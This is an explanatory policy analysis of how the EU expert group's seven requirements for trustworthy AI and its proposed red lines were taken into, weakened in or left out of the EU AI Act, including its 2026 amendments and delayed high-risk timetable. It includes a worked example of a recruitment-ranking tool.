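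The Commission had an interest in presenting its law as the result of long consultation, but the claim is credible because the law's requirements closely match the group's headings. The Commission also pointed out that the requirements were largely consistent with other international principles, including those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Some of the requirements would probably have been in any European law on AI.

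The proposal also took up the legal component that the group had set aside. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha, 2021), a response from researchers at the University of Birmingham, described the proposal as an attempt to give expression to "Lawful AI".

The link is weaker for the proposed ban on social scoring by public authorities. The Commission cited the Recommendations in support of the ban, along with a letter from more than 60 NGOs and a European Parliament report. The citation shows that officials knew the group's position but not whether it changed their minds.

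The proposal's levels of risk only resemble the group's recommendations. The proposal had a category of unacceptable risk, which the group had asked for and the White Paper had lacked. But Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the government, had also proposed five levels of risk in 2019, from no regulation to a complete ban. The European Commission described this scheme in its impact assessment, so it had more than one model to draw on.

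Most of the AI Act's legal structure came from product-safety law. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. This approach now covers more than 20 sectors, from toys to medical devices. The Commission extended it to AI, partly to protect the single market. Denmark had launched a prototype of a data ethics seal, Malta had a voluntary certification system for AI, and several other countries were considering binding rules, so a company selling across the EU might soon have had to meet different rules in each country.

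Parliament had been asking for action since before the group existed. In February 2017 it urged the Commission to study the effects of AI and legislate where necessary. In October 2020 it formally requested a law on the ethics of AI. The European Parliament's *framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) invoked Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. Parliament's requirements for high-risk AI included human oversight, safety, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy, environmental sustainability and redress. This list overlaps heavily with the group's, so some of the group's ideas may have reached the Commission through Parliament.

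### Parliament's Article 4a

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the proposal in December 2022. It wanted a narrower definition of AI and more exceptions, including one for national security. It also wanted providers of systems listed as high-risk to judge for themselves whether those systems were actually high-risk.

In its June 2023 position, Parliament accepted self-judgement but took the opposite approach on most points. It added mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments, stakeholder participation, and remedies for people subjected to AI systems. The group had recommended versions of all three in 2019, but so many organisations were asking for them by 2023 that the resemblance is weak evidence of the group's influence.

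One of the European Parliament's amendments does draw on the group's work. Parliament's rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache, led the work on a text that added Article 4a, which set out general principles for all AI systems. The principles were six of the group's seven requirements, all except accountability, in the same order and under almost the same names.

Article 4a looked like a return to the group's original idea that its requirements should apply to every AI system, but it was much weaker than its title suggested. Companies and other operators would have had to make their best efforts to follow the principles. For high-risk systems, they could do so by meeting the requirements already in the law. For other systems, they could use means such as standards and codes of conduct. The article expressly created no new obligations, so a regulator could have enforced very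 little under it.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement in December 2023. The final text omits Parliament's Article 4a and puts the principles in a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The recital credits the group and names all seven requirements, but it explains all of them except accountability, which was missing from Article 4a. Several of the explanations repeat Parliament's wording, with the verbs changed from commands to descriptions. The drafters evidently took the explanations from Parliament's article and restored the seventh name from the Guidelines. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council followed on 21 May.

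## Which of the group's requirements and red lines are in the AI Act?

For high-risk AI systems, most of the seven requirements have a binding counterpart in the AI Act. The exception is societal and environmental well-being, which is still almost entirely voluntary. The Act adopts the red lines less fully. It bans harmful social scoring and some police use of facial recognition, but it requires disclosure of covert AI rather than banning it, and it does not cover weapons.

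### Two recitals and a voluntary code

In Recital 7, part of the Act's introduction, lawmakers wrote that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the group's Guidelines into account. Recitals can guide interpretation but put no duty on any company.

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act lists all seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". The group had used "principles" only for the four more abstract values behind the requirements. Lawmakers probably changed the name to avoid confusion, since "requirements" in the Act are legal duties. Some of the recital's explanations are cautiously worded. The one on bias, for example, covers only "unfair biases that are prohibited by Union or national law", so it adds little to existing law.

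Article 95 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI) and the member states to encourage and facilitate codes of conduct, which companies are free not to join. The codes can apply the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to other systems. They can also cover elements of the Guidelines, environmental sustainability, inclusive design and stakeholder participation. They should have clear objectives and performance indicators, which would make them easier to check than the group's assessment list.

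The Act's high-risk category is small. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its answers to common questions about the Act. For those systems, the seven requirements have much the same legal status as in 2019, when they were voluntary.

### The requirement that was too vague for law

The table matches the seven requirements to the duties for high-risk systems. It follows the law as amended in July 2026, relying mainly on a law firm's marked-up version, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

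| The group's requirement | Main articles for high-risk systems | How far it is binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | 14 and 26 (oversight), 27 (fundamental rights impact assessment) | Largely; the impact assessment is mainly for public bodies |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management), 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Yes |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (quality and handling of data) | Data governance yes; privacy left mostly to the GDPR |
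| Transparency | 11 and 12 (documentation, logs), 13 (instructions), 26 (notice), 86 (explanation) | Largely |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (bias), 16 (accessibility) | Partly; inclusive design teams and stakeholder participation are voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general requirement | Voluntary, apart from duties on serious incidents |
| Accountability | 17 (quality management), 43 (conformity assessment), 86 (explanation) | Partly; redress left largely to other laws |

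EUobserver reported in 2022 that the European Commission had used only five of the seven requirements in its proposal, and quoted a "stealthy footnote" in the Commission's impact assessment about the ones it excluded. The footnote described environmental and social well-being as "aspirational principles" that were "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise".

EUobserver did not clearly name a second missing requirement, and its count is misleading. The Commission listed five requirements, but they are not five of the group's seven. It drew two of them, documentation and the provision of information, largely from the group's single requirement of transparency. It explained in footnotes that the documentation duties would serve accountability and the data rules would serve non-discrimination. It left out privacy because the GDPR already covered it. Privacy is therefore the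 best candidate for the second omission, but only well-being was left without legal force.

The criticism that the requirement is vague is fair for its social half, because an inspector would struggle to decide whether a product is good for democracy. It is much less fair for the environmental half, since engineers can measure how much electricity a system uses.

The final Act changed little on the environment. Environmental protection is now among the Act's stated aims, and serious harm to the environment counts as a serious incident. The 2024 text also required the Commission to request standards work on reducing AI systems' energy consumption. Osborne Clarke notes that it is unclear whether this requirement remains after the 2026 amendments.

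Lawmakers went further than the Commission in protecting people affected by AI systems. The Commission had planned rules that would work "without creating new rights", but the final Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions and a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the group had recommended.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a private employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The Act calls the seller the provider and the employer the deployer, and it lists recruitment as a high-risk use. A provider can exempt a listed product that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but never one that profiles people. Software that scores applicants on their personal data almost certainly profiles them, so it would not qualify for the exemption.

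Under the Guidelines, the company should begin with a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act puts this duty on deployers, mostly public bodies and private firms that provide public services. A city council that bought the software would have to do the assessment and send the results to a regulator, but an ordinary private employer would not, even though a rejected applicant is just as badly affected.

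The Act is firmer on bias than the group's list of questions. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance. But the Act does not define fairness either, and it does not require the provider to consult the communities affected.

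The Act helps with one conflict that the group left to developers, between checking for ethnic bias and protecting data on applicants' ethnicity. A new Article 4a, unrelated to the one Parliament proposed in 2023, allows providers to use such data if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, to deployers and other AI systems.

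Under *Article 26*, the employer must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. The software must be designed to let the overseer disregard or reverse a ranking. According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR, applicants can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their fundamental rights. The Guidelines called for explainability but gave applicants no right to demand it.

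Before selling a recruitment tool, however, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no independent body has to check the software. The provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark (the label for products that meet EU rules) and registers the system in an EU database. It also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, much as a developer following the Guidelines judges its own trade-offs.

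Unlike the Guidelines, the EU AI Act lets authorities check compliance afterwards and penalises breaches. The provider must keep its documentation for ten years and hand it over if a national authority gives reasons for requesting it. Under *Article 99*, a provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who fills in the details

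Many of the duties depend on words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently representative" and "acceptable", which harmonised standards are supposed to make precise. The European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write the standards at the Commission's request. A provider may use another method, but must then show for itself that the method meets the law, so most companies have a strong reason to follow the standards.

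In its impact assessment, the European Commission defended this arrangement by arguing that "market-driven standards" are easier to update than a law. That argument is convincing for cybersecurity tests but less so for fairness, where a standard might have to set how large a gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women is tolerable. That choice is political as well as technical, so the membership of the committees matters for the same reason that the expert group's did.

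The Act contains some safeguards for standard-setting. Participants must seek balanced representation of interests and effective participation of all relevant stakeholders, but the Act sets no quotas, and the same paragraph also requires them to promote investment and competitiveness. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards are late or do too little for fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time.

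### The delay until December 2027

The standards were late, which became a reason to postpone the high-risk duties. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI as part of a package of amendments. Under its plan, the duties would have started once standards and other support were available, but no more than 16 months late for listed uses such as recruitment and 12 months late for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council instead set fixed dates that match those maximum delays.

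The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers said the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the burden on companies heavier than they had expected.

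The current timetable below comes from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and *Article 113* of the Act.

| Rules | Start |
| --- | --- |
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
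| High-risk systems for listed uses, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

In December 2026, the company with the ranking software does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, though other laws, such as the GDPR, still apply to it. The high-risk requirements will begin to apply more than eight years after the Guidelines came out.

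### Red lines and prohibitions

The bans have been in force for longer. The group dropped the term "red lines" from its Guidelines, but the Commission later used it in the impact assessment to describe its planned prohibitions. The table compares the Act with the four proposals Metzinger described.

| Proposed red line | In the AI Act | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizen scoring | Article 5 bans scoring that leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context harm | Scoring without such effects |
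| Automatic identification by facial recognition | Article 5 bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Excepted police uses, later analysis of recordings, and private uses that data protection law allows |
| Covert AI | Article 50 requires disclosure to people who interact with an AI system | No notice where the machine is obvious; some law enforcement systems |
| Research on autonomous weapons | None; Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes | All of it, as far as the Act is concerned |

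The ban on social scoring comes closest to the group's original demand. In 2021 the Commission planned to prohibit scoring only by public authorities, but the final ban applies to companies too. The Commission's impact assessment named a Danish and a Dutch system alongside China's as examples of social scoring. But the law prohibits only certain consequences of a score, not scoring itself, so a court may have to decide whether a particular disadvantage was disproportionate.

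Lawmakers were less strict on facial recognition. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a national law that allows it and approval from a judge or an independent authority. In urgent cases, they can request approval up to 24 hours after they start. These rules are much closer to the "proportionate use" in the group's public draft than to a red line. In the consultation on the White Paper, 55% of the citizens who responded wanted a ban on such systems in public spaces. The Commission rejected a complete ban because it considered some uses justified, such as responding to an imminent terrorist threat.

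The AI Act largely meets the group's original concern about covert AI. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This rule is stricter than the wording in the group's draft.

Weapons are the clearest failure from Metzinger's point of view. Parliament wanted to classify autonomous military systems as high-risk, but the Commission kept exclusively military uses out of the proposal because they fall under the EU's separate rules on foreign and security policy. This legal reason for leaving weapons out of the Act does not address the ethical objection to them.

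The Act also bans practices that were not among these four red lines, including emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal article, notes that the final Act has more prohibitions than the proposal and credits EU advisory bodies and NGOs with an important role in protecting fundamental rights. One of those NGOs was Access Now, a member of the expert group. In 2021 the Commission rejected the NGOs' request to ban predictive policing, arguing that safeguards would be enough, but the final law bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Breaching any prohibition can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, under *Chapter XII* of the EU AI Act.

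### Categories before principles

The group wanted its seven requirements to apply to every AI system, in ways that depended on context. Under the Act, a company first determines its system's risk category, and the full requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had called this division too crude in 2020. In the White Paper consultation, 42.5% of respondents supported limiting the requirements to high-risk systems and 30.6% had doubts. Small and medium-sized companies favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it.

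The main argument for categories is that companies know in advance what the law requires, and makers of harmless products avoid the cost of compliance. Advance knowledge is important when a breach can lead to a fine of millions of euros. A general duty to be fair would be very hard to enforce with such fines. The Commission also considered letting providers assess their own risk against general criteria, but rejected this because it would leave them uncertain whether the rules applied.

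However, much then depends on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission admitted in the impact assessment that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, so the list rests partly on judgement. The Commission can add uses by itself, but only within the eight listed areas. A harmful product in another area could escape the requirements until Parliament and the Council changed the law. Lawmakers also allowed providers to exempt some listed systems, which brought back some of the uncertainty that the list was meant to remove.

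Classifying systems by use is also awkward for a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks. The Commission's 2021 plan had no separate rules for such models, but Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a category based on a model's capabilities and impact. The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice on how to do this, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

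These rules probably did not come from the expert group. The group had reduced its discussion of long-term risks to a footnote, and its seven requirements include no separate duties for the most capable models.
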